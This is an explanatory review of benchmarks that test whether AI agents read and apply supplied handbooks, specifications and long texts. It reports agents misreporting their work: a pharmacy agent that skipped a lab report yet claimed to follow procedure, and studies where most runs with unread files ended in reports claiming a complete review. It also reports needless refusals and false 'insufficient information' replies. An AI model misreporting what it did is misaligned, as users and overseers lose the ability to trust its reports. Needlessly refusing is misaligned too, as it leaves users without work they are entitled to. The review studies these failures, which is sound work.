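# Benchmarks of whether AI agents read and apply the documents and specifications they are given

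## What these benchmarks test and how they separate reading from remembering

Benchmarks of document use test whether an AI agent works from the documents people give it, such as a company handbook or a software specification, or falls back on what it learned in training. In one failure described in *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a pharmacy's handbook and a lab report. The handbook barred authorization requests to insurers based on lab results more than six months old, and the report was one day past that limit. The agent sent a request without opening the report, then told its user that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure."

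An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file reader, a terminal or email. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, passes text to it and carries out its actions. The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (pieces of words). A file on disk stays outside that window until a tool call brings its text in, so an agent can have access to a document without having read any of it.

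A supplied document is any file, manual, policy, specification or paper that the agent should treat as its source. Prior knowledge is what the model learned in training. The two often agree. For example, companies tend to have similar expense policies, so an agent can still get much of the work right without opening the one it was given.

### Five steps at which an agent can fail

The pharmacy agent skipped a file and then misreported what it had done. These are separate faults, and fixing one may not affect the other, so it helps to split the job into five steps.

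1. Finding the document. An archive may hold several versions of the same rule. The builders of *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) scatter a company's current rules across playbooks, change logs and team chats, then plant dated drafts and expired rates beside them, among thousands of background pages. They also even out file lengths, naming patterns and modification times. Coding agents inspect such details, and could otherwise pick out the right file without reading anything.

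2. Opening it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, each small enough to fit in every model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread.

3. Keeping its details over a long task. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, had coding agents write function after function under one standing rule. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function. The decline was uneven, and much of it came within the first three or four functions.

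4. Applying them. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put agents in folders of public-service records with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up a pending matter in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

5. Reporting truthfully what was done. Of the runs in which Smyth and colleagues found unread files, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. Most of those reports claimed a complete review; the rest left the gap unmentioned.

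Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. Kozachek and Srivastava tested ten models, mostly older or small ones. Under open prompts such as "Do what you want," the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something in only 18.7%, which is hardly a fault, since nobody had asked for any output. The results were more worrying when agents were told to write a short summary of the files in the directory. They produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. Some may have taken "the directory" to mean the top folder, as the records were in subfolders. Even so, a grader who checked only that a summary existed would have credited many agents that never looked at the records.

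### Telling reading from remembering

The simplest precaution is to invent the content, such as the laws of a made-up country, so that no model can have learned it already. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a study of ways to build a document into a model's weights, uses short passages about people and places with nonsense names, then checks that the model does no better than chance when it answers the questions without the passage.

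In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, replaced the names and numbers with fictitious ones under rules that kept each text coherent, and asked matching questions about both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on the real texts and 92.30% on the invented ones, but only about 2% of its wrong answers to reasoning questions on the invented texts repeated the real-world answer. Unfamiliar material seems to be a little harder to reason about even for a model that reads it, so a drop of a few points does not show that the model ignored the text.

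A no-document control measures prior knowledge by removing the document and testing how much of the task the model still solves. On CL-bench, a set of tasks built on new or obscure knowledge, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a solve rate below 1% without the documents. Another model may know more than the one tested, so Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, repeat the control for every model and every question. With no passage to read, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 1,422 of 1,825 questions about events between 2020 and early 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 answered 749.

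Neither method shows what an agent did in a particular run, so researchers turn to the trace, also called a transcript. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls and intermediate results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* argues for reading traces because average pass rates, used alone, hide important differences. Smyth and colleagues used traces to count a file as touched once a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool's output, which is a lenient test. They had also planted defects in the files and listed the lines an agent needed to see to spot each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all those lines had reached the model and 1.8% of the time when they had not, so lucky guesses were rare, at least for these defects. The researchers designed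 their five jobs to bring out incomplete reading, so the rate of unread files is a poor guide to other work, but the gap between 83.2% and 1.8% depends less on that choice.

Traces also show when an agent took a correct answer from the wrong source. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) has agents look up figures in scanned financial records. In 13 attempts that would otherwise have passed, the agent took its numbers from another copy of a volume, a statute or the benchmark's own materials, so the evaluators counted these attempts as failures. In four other correct attempts, all by Grok, the figures appeared in no tool output, but these still counted as passes because the grader checked only the number.

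A trace cannot establish that the text affected the agent's work once it was in the context window, but a marker word can. The researcher adds an instruction to include an arbitrary phrase that no agent would write unprompted, then checks the work for it. McMillan told coding agents, in a file the harness loaded at the start, to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without that file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so wherever it did appear, the instruction had taken effect. McMillan treats the marker only as a proxy. Copying a one-line comment takes no understanding, and an agent could do it every time and still misapply a rule that has exceptions.

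Software benchmarks can use hidden tests, which are automatic checks of a program's behaviour that the agent does not see while it works. The agent cannot fit its program to the tests, so it has to get the required behaviour from the specification or from prior knowledge. Passing does not by itself show which source it used. If a specification asks for a list in ascending order, an agent that never opened it will probably pass. The informative tests check behaviour that a programmer would not have guessed.

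### Altered documents

One way to separate reading from remembering is to change a rule or fact in the document so that the remembered answer is wrong. The technique comes from question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions with a supporting passage and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name, a procedure known as entity substitution. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought was relying on memory.

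They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted its new answers into three classes: the original answer, the substitute, or something else. With *p_o* as the share of original answers and *p_s* as the share of substitutes, they defined a memorization ratio:

*M_R* = *p_o* / (*p_o* + *p_s*)

The ratio is 0 if all answers of those two kinds follow the passage and 1 if they all follow memory. The formula excludes answers of the third class, though they were common.

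The models were small by present standards. One trained on general questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and one trained on news questions reverted to the original answer in up to 75% of cases. On questions seen in training or similar to them, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Adding altered passages to the training data was enough to cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

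More recent models often follow the passage over what they learned in training. Lai and Huang gave models passages containing a planted false answer about real events. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the falsehood on 79.9% of the questions from before its training cutoff, and GPT-5.1 on 42.7%. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 to check the passage's reliability but to answer from it or abstain, the figure rose to 74.8%. Lai and Huang score those answers as errors, whereas Longpre and colleagues treat following the passage as the desired behaviour. A news passage only reports whom a president appointed and can be wrong, while a company's handbook sets the rule for when its invoices need approval. An altered-document test is therefore fair only if the agent has good reason to treat the document as binding.

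Suppose a company's usual handbook requires a manager's approval for any invoice above 10,000 dollars, and a model learned this figure in training. A tester lowers the threshold in the handbook to 5,000 dollars and gives the agent an invoice for 7,500 dollars. Three kinds of agent would behave as follows.

| Agent | Threshold of 10,000 dollars | Threshold of 5,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the handbook and applies it | Pays | Holds for approval |
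| Relies on the remembered rule | Pays | Pays |
| Sends every invoice to a manager | Holds for approval | Holds for approval |

Under the original rule, an agent that reads the handbook and one that works from memory both correctly pay the invoice. No invoice amount could distinguish them, because the handbook matches what the second agent remembers. After the rule is changed, the two agents act differently only on invoices between 5,000 and 10,000 dollars. An invoice for 3,000 or 12,000 dollars gets the same treatment under either threshold, so it can't distinguish them.

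If an agent pays the 7,500-dollar invoice under the altered rule, that suggests it relied on memory. It may instead have read the new threshold and lost track of it twenty steps later. The trace helps distinguish these cases because it records whether the agent opened the handbook. Holding the invoice suggests that the agent read the rule, or that it is cautious regardless of the rule. To rule out blanket caution, the tester needs to run the agent with both versions of the handbook and check whether its answer changes with the rule. An agent might also cite a limit of 2,500 dollars, which is in neither source, and that would suggest it misread the rule or invented the figure.

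*Encode Once, Answer Many* uses the same paired design, with two copies of a passage that differ in one fact. An agent guessing at random between two answers would still be right on both copies a quarter of the time, so one correct pair is weak evidence that it read the passage. Panavas and colleagues change the thresholds and named authorities for each task, so an agent can't answer from memory of a standard version.

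### Rubrics and strict grading

Real office work usually involves several decisions, so evaluators grade it with a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria such as whether the invoice is on hold, whether the right manager has a message, and whether everyone else's records are unchanged. The handbook tasks of Panavas and colleagues average 12.7 criteria, and the CL-bench tasks of Dou and colleagues average 16.6. Both teams use strict grading, under which a run passes only if it meets every criterion. The usual headline figure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass, averaged over tasks. Evaluators may run each task several times to get a steadier estimate, but they average the attempts rather than picking the best.

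Strict grading turns small error rates into large failure rates. If an agent meets each of a task's 13 criteria 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them in about 51% of runs (0.95^13). It will miss exactly one in about 35% (13 × 0.05 × 0.95^12), so roughly 86% of runs miss at most one. At 99% per criterion the strict pass rate would be 88%, and at 90% it would be 25%. An agent can therefore do most of the job and still get a low strict score. Panavas and colleagues still defend the method because the missed criterion is often an approval gate or a hold, and a workflow that breaks one of those has failed.

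Real criteria are correlated, so the arithmetic is only a guide. An agent that never opens the handbook will miss several criteria together, and some tasks are harder throughout. The effect is visible in the results of Panavas and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest reasoning setting, passed 21.9% of runs under strict grading and roughly 46% with one miss allowed. With thirteen independent criteria, the same strict score would correspond to about 57% with one miss allowed. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same strict score, 21.5%, but rose only to about 32% because its failed runs more often missed two or more criteria.

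## Finding facts and instructions inside long texts

The simplest tests of reading use no files or tools. The tester puts a whole text into the model's context window and asks one question about it. In the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023, the text is long filler (the haystack) with one unrelated sentence (the needle) inserted in it.

Suppose the needle is "The spare key to the boathouse is under the third flowerpot" and the haystack is 100,000 tokens of essays. The tester puts the needle at the start and asks the model where the spare key is, then moves it a tenth of the way in and asks again, and so on to the end. Repeating this with shorter and longer haystacks gives a grid of scores by haystack length and needle position. The key is invented, so a right answer almost certainly comes from the text.

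The needle is also easy to spot. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims that readers wrote about whole books, argues that an unrelated sentence is easier to retrieve and that the task is a poor proxy for real work. A sentence about a boathouse key stands out in an essay about taxation, whereas the rule an agent needs from a company handbook is one among hundreds that look much like it.

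*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested how the position of information in a long input affects models' accuracy. Models answered questions from a set of documents and looked up values in a long list of keys, with the needed item placed at different positions. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), accuracy was highest when the item was at the very beginning or end and dropped noticeably when it was in the middle, even for models built for long inputs. A benchmark whose answers are mostly in opening paragraphs will therefore overstate how well models find information in long texts.

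*RULER* (Hsieh et al., 2024) made the task harder by hiding several needles at once and adding tracing (following a chain of references from one item to the next) and aggregation (combining information from all over the text, for example to find its most common words). Kutomanov reports that nearly all of the 17 models tested found a single needle flawlessly. All 17 had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half performed satisfactorily at that length. So by 2024 the original test had largely stopped distinguishing between models, and the size of a context window was a poor guide to how much text a model could use.

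### Facts that share no words with the question

In the boathouse example, the question and the needle both contain "spare key", so a model can find the sentence by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) argues that many long-context benchmarks have this weakness, including some built from real documents. Its needles share as few words as possible with the question.

In one of their needles, a character called Yuki lives next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A search for "Dresden" would find nothing useful. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, notice that the sentence about Yuki is therefore relevant, and infer that Yuki has been to the city. Yuki's name can't come from prior knowledge, so a model that misses the sentence can only guess, however well it knows Dresden.

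All 13 models in the study had advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. They did well on texts shorter than 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Those models are old now, but small open models still show the effect. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. On a question-answering task from RULER, the same model scored 77.0% at 32,000 tokens. The two tasks differ in more than how many words the question shares with the text, so wording can't account for the whole 60-point gap. Still, anyone who saw only the RULER score would badly overestimate what this model can find.

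Supplied documents often use different words from the agent's task. A handbook may forbid "hospitality from vendors" while the task concerns concert tickets from a supplier. Agents often look for rules with an exact-text search, so an agent that searches for "tickets" may find nothing and conclude that no rule applies.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the needle it relied on. It also adds a second needle that states a fact explicitly, which agrees with world knowledge in one version and contradicts it in another. The contradictory version is a small altered document. In the Yuki example, the added sentence might say that the opera house is in Leipzig.

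### Following many instructions at once

A handbook or specification mostly contains instructions, and many of them apply at the same time. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test of how many a model can handle. The model writes a business report, and each instruction requires it to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The researchers took 500 words from US companies' annual filings, raised the number of instructions from 10 to 500, and used a program to check each report.

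The best of 20 models included 68% of the required words when given 500 instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 or more instructions and then declined, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku fell sharply early on and levelled off at 7–15%. Models were most likely to miss later items on the list at around 150 to 200 instructions. Past 300, the errors were spread more evenly, so putting the important rules first would help less. At high counts, most errors were omissions, and in few cases did a model use a similar word, such as "accountable", instead of the required one.

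That ceiling is now much higher. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, re-ran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that newer models included all 500 words. It needed a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5 held 99% accuracy up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750.

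Some failures in Arize's runs had little to do with forgetting. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words in the list. At the highest counts, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use its whole output allowance on reasoning and write almost no report.

Instructions to include a word are among the easiest to follow because they have no exceptions, need no interpretation, and let the model work through the list as it writes. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used a harder mixture: a word-count range, a set first word and closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs, a ban on exclamation marks, and a growing list of required and forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 93.8% of its short essays with ten rules, 23.8% with forty, and none with eighty. The other four models were also at or near zero with eighty rules.

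Strict grading accounts for some of this. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did in the ten-rule essays, and the rules were independent, it would have passed about 77% of the forty-rule essays (0.938^4). It passed less than a third of that share, so it must have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. This may be partly because each extra required word leaves less room for the others in an essay of limited length.

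Kutomanov tried to remove such complications by using only one kind of instruction, which was to replace one given word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, could handle about 37 or 38 of these rules while making 95% of replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Accuracy seems to depend on how many times a model has to apply its rules as well as on the number of rules.

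Instructions in real agent applications are fewer and messier. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected examples averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and performance generally declined as either number rose. According to Kutomanov, the best model in that study satisfied every constraint in fewer than 30% of the examples. Constraints on tone or content are hard to check with a program, so evaluators often use another model as the judge, which introduces its own errors. Kutomanov also cites Harada and colleagues, who gave models ten instructions at once. A judge model scored the results at 0.657, while a program scored them at 0.213.

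### Text that accumulates during the work

In all these tests the model receives everything at the start, whereas an agent builds up its context as it works and has to decide what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) takes 15 office-style tasks from an earlier agent benchmark and rebuilds the services they use, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and an online shop. A generator adds more courses, messages or products while the wording of each task stays the same. *LOCA-bench* measures an environment's size by the number of tokens in all the tool output an agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000. Each size has 75 runs, and a run passes only if the final state of the environment is correct.

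| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Two of these models could not have held the largest environments in their windows. Gemini 3 Flash had room for four times as much text and still passed only 17.3% of runs, so limited space is not the whole explanation. (Scores on CL-bench also fall as its documents get longer.)

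But a larger environment also gives the agent more work. If an agent has to record every final exam in a spreadsheet, doubling the number of courses roughly doubles the entries it has to get right, and one wrong entry fails the run. The slope in the table therefore probably overstates the harm from long context alone.

The traces are better evidence that agents were handling their sources worse. In one run, the agent was told to use the format of an existing file and keep its column names, but it made up its own columns without ever opening the file. Another agent had to find all products that met certain criteria in a shop with more than 200 products. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped. A third correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

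Zeng and colleagues also found that agents' tool use largely levelled off once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, so the agents examined a smaller and smaller share of the material as it grew.

Changes to the harness recovered some of the loss. The most consistent gain came from letting the model write code that calls the tools and returns only the final result. The code can go through every page of a product list without filling the context window. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 10.7% to 24.0%.

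More elaborate software did not always improve scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 34.0% in the researchers' plain harness, 49.3% with Anthropic's version of code-based tool calling, and 26.7% in the Claude Agent framework, where it sometimes handed work to subagents without giving them the tools they needed. The model and tasks were the same in all three cases, so a score on this benchmark depends on both the model and the harness.

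### Text the model never receives

A harness can also lose part of a document before the model sees it. The Agent Reading Test (2026) tests for this by planting marker words (canary tokens) in pages of web documentation. An agent completes ten tasks that require reading the pages and answering questions. Sixteen of the 20 points depend on the markers, which a scoring form checks against a known list, and a person awards the other four by judging the answers.

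Which markers an agent misses is more useful to know than its total score. Two agents might both score 12. One finds every marker in the long pages but none in the tabbed sections, so its harness may have dropped panels that a human visitor would click to open. The other finds the markers in the tabbed sections but none late in a long page, so its harness probably cut the page off at a fixed length. In both cases the model may have read everything it received.

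If a marker is missing from the model's answer, the tool may have dropped it or the model may have overlooked it. The trace shows which happened if it records the tool's output as the model received it, not just the page's address. Without that check, an evaluator could blame the model for ignoring a paragraph that a web-fetching tool had removed. Users face a similar problem, because an agent that says "The documentation doesn't mention this setting" may have received only the first half of the page.

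When the text in LOCA-bench exceeded a model's context window, the harness discarded the oldest part, so an agent could lose a policy it had read at the start. Zeng and colleagues saw agents call tools again to recover what they had lost, which works only if the agent realises something is missing.

### How current models score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on MRCR, a long-context test descended from the needle test. In this version, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score is the model's best at any reasoning setting. OpenAI compares only its own models on this test and gives no figures for Claude or Gemini.

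Eliav compares models from different developers, though the models are from earlier in 2026. The text is a reference work on 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures. All five models answered 98–100% of simple questions correctly when the text was no longer than 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 93–100% and Claude Sonnet 5 got 67–87%, depending on the format of the text. No format was best for every model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to format. At 128,000 tokens, it answered 38.3% correctly from plain text and more than 80% from the same facts in tables, prose or text with headings.

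In 5,760 attempts, the models never invented an answer when the text didn't contain one, but they refused to answer more often as the text got longer. In three-quarters of Sonnet 5's wrong answers at 512,000 tokens, in the format with headings, the model replied that it had insufficient information, although the fact was in the text. Refusing is safer than making something up, but for an agent working from a handbook it can have the same result as not reading the rule.

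Leading models now score near the maximum on several older tests. Single-needle tests stopped separating models in 2024, and IFScale's original range of 10 to 500 words no longer separates the leading ones. MRCR still shows a small gap for GPT-6 Astra beyond 512,000 tokens, but none below that length. NoLiMa remains hard for small open models.

### From finding a rule to using it later

A retrieval question identifies what the model should look for, such as the location of a spare key. An agent gets no such prompt during a long job. It may read a handbook's approval limit at step 3 and need to recognise at step 40 that the limit applies to an invoice, though its task says only to clear the payment queue. A perfect MRCR score suggests that the model could quote the rule if asked, but does not show whether it would think of the rule without being asked.

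One of the dialogue tests that Kutomanov reviews comes close to separating the two. In MMMT-IF (2024), models answered questions about images over up to 20 turns while requirements for their answers accumulated, such as a required word or a limit on sentence length. The share of requirements they met fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average, so the models could evidently meet many of the requirements they had been missing.

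In a later test, SEQUOR (2026), compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% over 50 turns, and by more than 38% when several constraints applied at once. Replacing a constraint partway through brought compliance back to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before.

Rules that have been revised are also hard to track. Wang and Sun, also in Kutomanov's review, gave models a stream of updates to named values and asked for the latest value of each. With text length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had two values to track, but right less than 5% of the time with 46. The text included every update, but the old values interfered with the new ones. The same could happen to an agent that reads three versions of an expense policy together.

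Even a model that finds the right passage may use it less well in a long text, according to the title of *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025). Newer models' gains on keyword lists have not fully carried over to office work. GPT-5.5 could fit nearly all of 5,000 required words into a report, but it still failed most runs on the handbook tasks of *HANDBOOK.md*, which include rules that an agent may read long before it needs them.

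## CL-bench and tasks that need knowledge found only in the supplied text

A test of whether a model can use a rule, and not just quote it, needs a task that depends on a rule the model did not learn in training. Tencent and Fudan University released CL-bench, a set of 1,899 such tasks, in February 2026. In some, the model receives the laws and past cases of an invented country and has to decide a dispute.

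Tanzer and colleagues built a precursor, MTOB, in 2023. Models had to translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using one grammar book. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists MTOB among long-text benchmarks, though models must both find the right page and apply the grammar to new sentences.

CL-bench puts the whole text in the model's context window from the start, with no tools and no files to search. The model can't fail to find or open the text, but it can still lose track of the details or misapply them.

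### How the tasks rule out prior knowledge

Dou and colleagues had experts write 500 texts, their tasks and 31,607 grading criteria. The work took about 20 hours per text. A model's input averages 10,400 tokens and never exceeds 65,000. About half the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks build on the solutions to earlier ones.

The experts made the knowledge new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as a programming language with its own syntax. They altered real material, such as historical events, scientific definitions or technical specifications. They also used niche or very recent material, such as new product manuals and research findings.

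The three methods don't protect equally well against answers from memory. Altered material makes the toughest test because the model's memory misleads it. A recent manual is new only to models whose training ended before it came out. Tencent has published the whole dataset, including the criteria, so even the invented texts may be in the training data of later models. Dou and colleagues report scores by category rather than by method, so readers can't tell from the scores how often a model relied on memory when the text contradicted it.

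| Category | What the text contains | Tasks | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as a new financial instrument | 663 | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | Formal rules, such as those of a new game | 566 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data or a simulated environment | 199 | 18.1% |

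In much of the last category, the model has to work out the rule from evidence in the text, so a low score there may reflect weak inference more than weak reading.

As a control, Dou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, the best model in their study, at high reasoning effort on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks with the texts removed. It solved 0.9% of them, compared with 23.7% of the full set when it had the texts. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.1, at least, needs the texts to solve the tasks.

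GPT-5.1's score without the text is weaker evidence that the model knew none of the content. Many criteria concern formats or procedures that appear only in the text, so under strict grading a model that already knew all the facts would still fail if it left out a required label. The share of individual criteria that GPT-5.1 met without the text would have been more informative.

### Scores in early 2026 and since

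The ten models in the first study solved 17.2% of tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, second to GPT-5.1, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, less than the older GPT-5.1. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 tended to lose track of cause and effect in long texts and to break explicit constraints.

Even within law, scores depended on the form of the knowledge. On tasks about regulations and legal provisions, where a model has to find an explicit rule and apply it, every model solved more than 29% and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Models did much worse on legal advice, where they have to weigh evidence and decide which principles matter. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on those tasks.

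More reasoning raised scores only slightly. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, and Kimi K2 gained the most, 5.7 points. GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse in several subcategories.

Scores also fell as texts got longer. Most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks with texts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those with texts over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest texts, solving 16.2% of those tasks. Some of this decline probably comes from the mix of tasks, because the hardest category, empirical discovery, also has the longest inputs on average.

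As of 24 May 2026, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting led the public leaderboard with 27.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 entries with 20.8% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Those standings predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best score may well be higher now. Anyone can run the published scripts and submit graded results, which the benchmark's team checks before posting (Tencent Hunyuan, *CL-bench family*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes the scores on its *CL-bench* page from the same leaderboard, so they aren't a second measurement.

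### Ignoring a text and misusing it

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. The clearest definitions are in a sequel built on everyday records, *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2026). An answer ignores the text if a necessary fact or constraint never appears in it. An answer misuses the text if the model draws on the material but misreads a piece of it or combines the pieces wrongly. These are the figures for five of the ten models in the original study:

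| Model | Tasks solved | Failures that ignored the text | Failures that misused it | Failures with a format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because one answer can contain several errors. For GPT-5.1, the shares of failed answers that ignored the supplied text and that misused it add up to 116.8%, so at least 16.8% did both. An answer might leave out one rule and miscalculate when applying another.

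GPT-5.1 ignores the supplied text in about 42% of all attempts, compared with about 57% for the weaker Doubao 1.6. The difference is smaller for misuse, at about 47% and 55%. Dou and colleagues conclude that stronger models attend to the text better but still struggle to interpret it, because the share of failures that involve ignoring the text falls as scores rise, while the share that involve misusing it stays at 60–66%. But stronger models fail less often, so a steady share of failures can still mean less misuse overall.

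It is unclear how far the labels can be trusted. Neither paper's main text identifies who or what assigned them, or gives a rate of agreement between labellers. Dou and colleagues report accuracy checks only for pass-or-fail grading. A ten-point gap between the strongest and weakest models probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of two or three points may not.

"Ignored" is also a judgment about the answer only, so it can cover cases where a rule appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer.

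One of the published failures involved the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system, SkyNet Logistics. The model had to turn an operator's requests into commands, refuse any that were unsafe, and offer a compliant alternative that used only documented functions. The operator wanted drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and demanded a function called `force_launch_override()` to bypass the safety checks. The documentation contains no such function.

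Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it because it was undocumented. Its alternative plan left out `Safety_request_airspace()`, a call the documentation requires, and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four criteria and failed.

The model may have read the requirement for an airspace request and failed to act on it, although the omission looks like ignoring the text. Its explanation mentioned ERR-1002, an error code apparently connected with that step. The missing drone number has little to do with the documentation, because the operator had supplied the number.

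The operator had named the override function, so the model only had to look it up in the documentation. But the model had to notice for itself that the airspace rule applied, because nobody had mentioned airspace.

### Requirements that the request does not mention

A July 2026 study by Zhong, Li and colleagues, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, suggests that this pattern is common. The researchers first tested whether models fail on CL-bench because they can't find the right passages. They tried twelve published methods. Some retrieve or reorganise the text, while others have the model criticise its own answer or grade it against a checklist the model wrote.

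GPT-5.1 at medium effort solved 22.55% of tasks when simply given the full text, which falls between the low-effort and high-effort scores that Dou and colleagues found. The best of the twelve methods reached 23.33% and the worst 19.00%. All twelve scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, so the researchers probably ran these methods on a sample. The margin of error for a sample that size is nearly five points either way, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely.

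They then sorted the criteria into two kinds. Content criteria concern the facts in an answer, and specification criteria concern whether the answer follows a local rule about its form, procedure or checks. For example, a user might ask for anomalies in a stream of events, with a 40,000-token manual that requires the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever an event number is missing. Identifying the missing number is content and writing the flag is specification, so an answer that reports the gap in other words fails.

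Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program classify every criterion, and counted a label only when both agreed. They labeled 55.4% of criteria as specification, 22.6% as content and the rest as ambiguous. Three annotators with doctoral-level training checked 300 criteria and agreed with more than 90% of the unambiguous labels.

Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specification criteria to the supplied material, mostly to explicit statements, rather than to the experts' private preferences. Only 0.4% couldn't be derived from the material, and for the remaining 4.1% the excerpt they examined was too short to judge. These figures don't cover the benchmark's other criteria. Only 23.3% of specification criteria could be inferred from the user's request. A method that searches for passages resembling the request will tend to miss the others, which may be why retrieval helped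 so little.

To test this explanation, the researchers had each model list the rules in the text before answering, then write a draft that followed them, check it against the list and fix any violations. GPT-5.1 rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro from 16.14% to 22.31%, and the small open model Qwen3.5-27B from 14.14% to 19.42%. A general self-critique with the same amount of computation didn't improve scores, and replacing the lists with those from other tasks lowered scores below the starting point. The benefit therefore seems to depend on having the right rules. However, the researchers also showed the models sample lists from other tasks to teach them the style, so some of the gain may come from learning what this kind of grader looks for.

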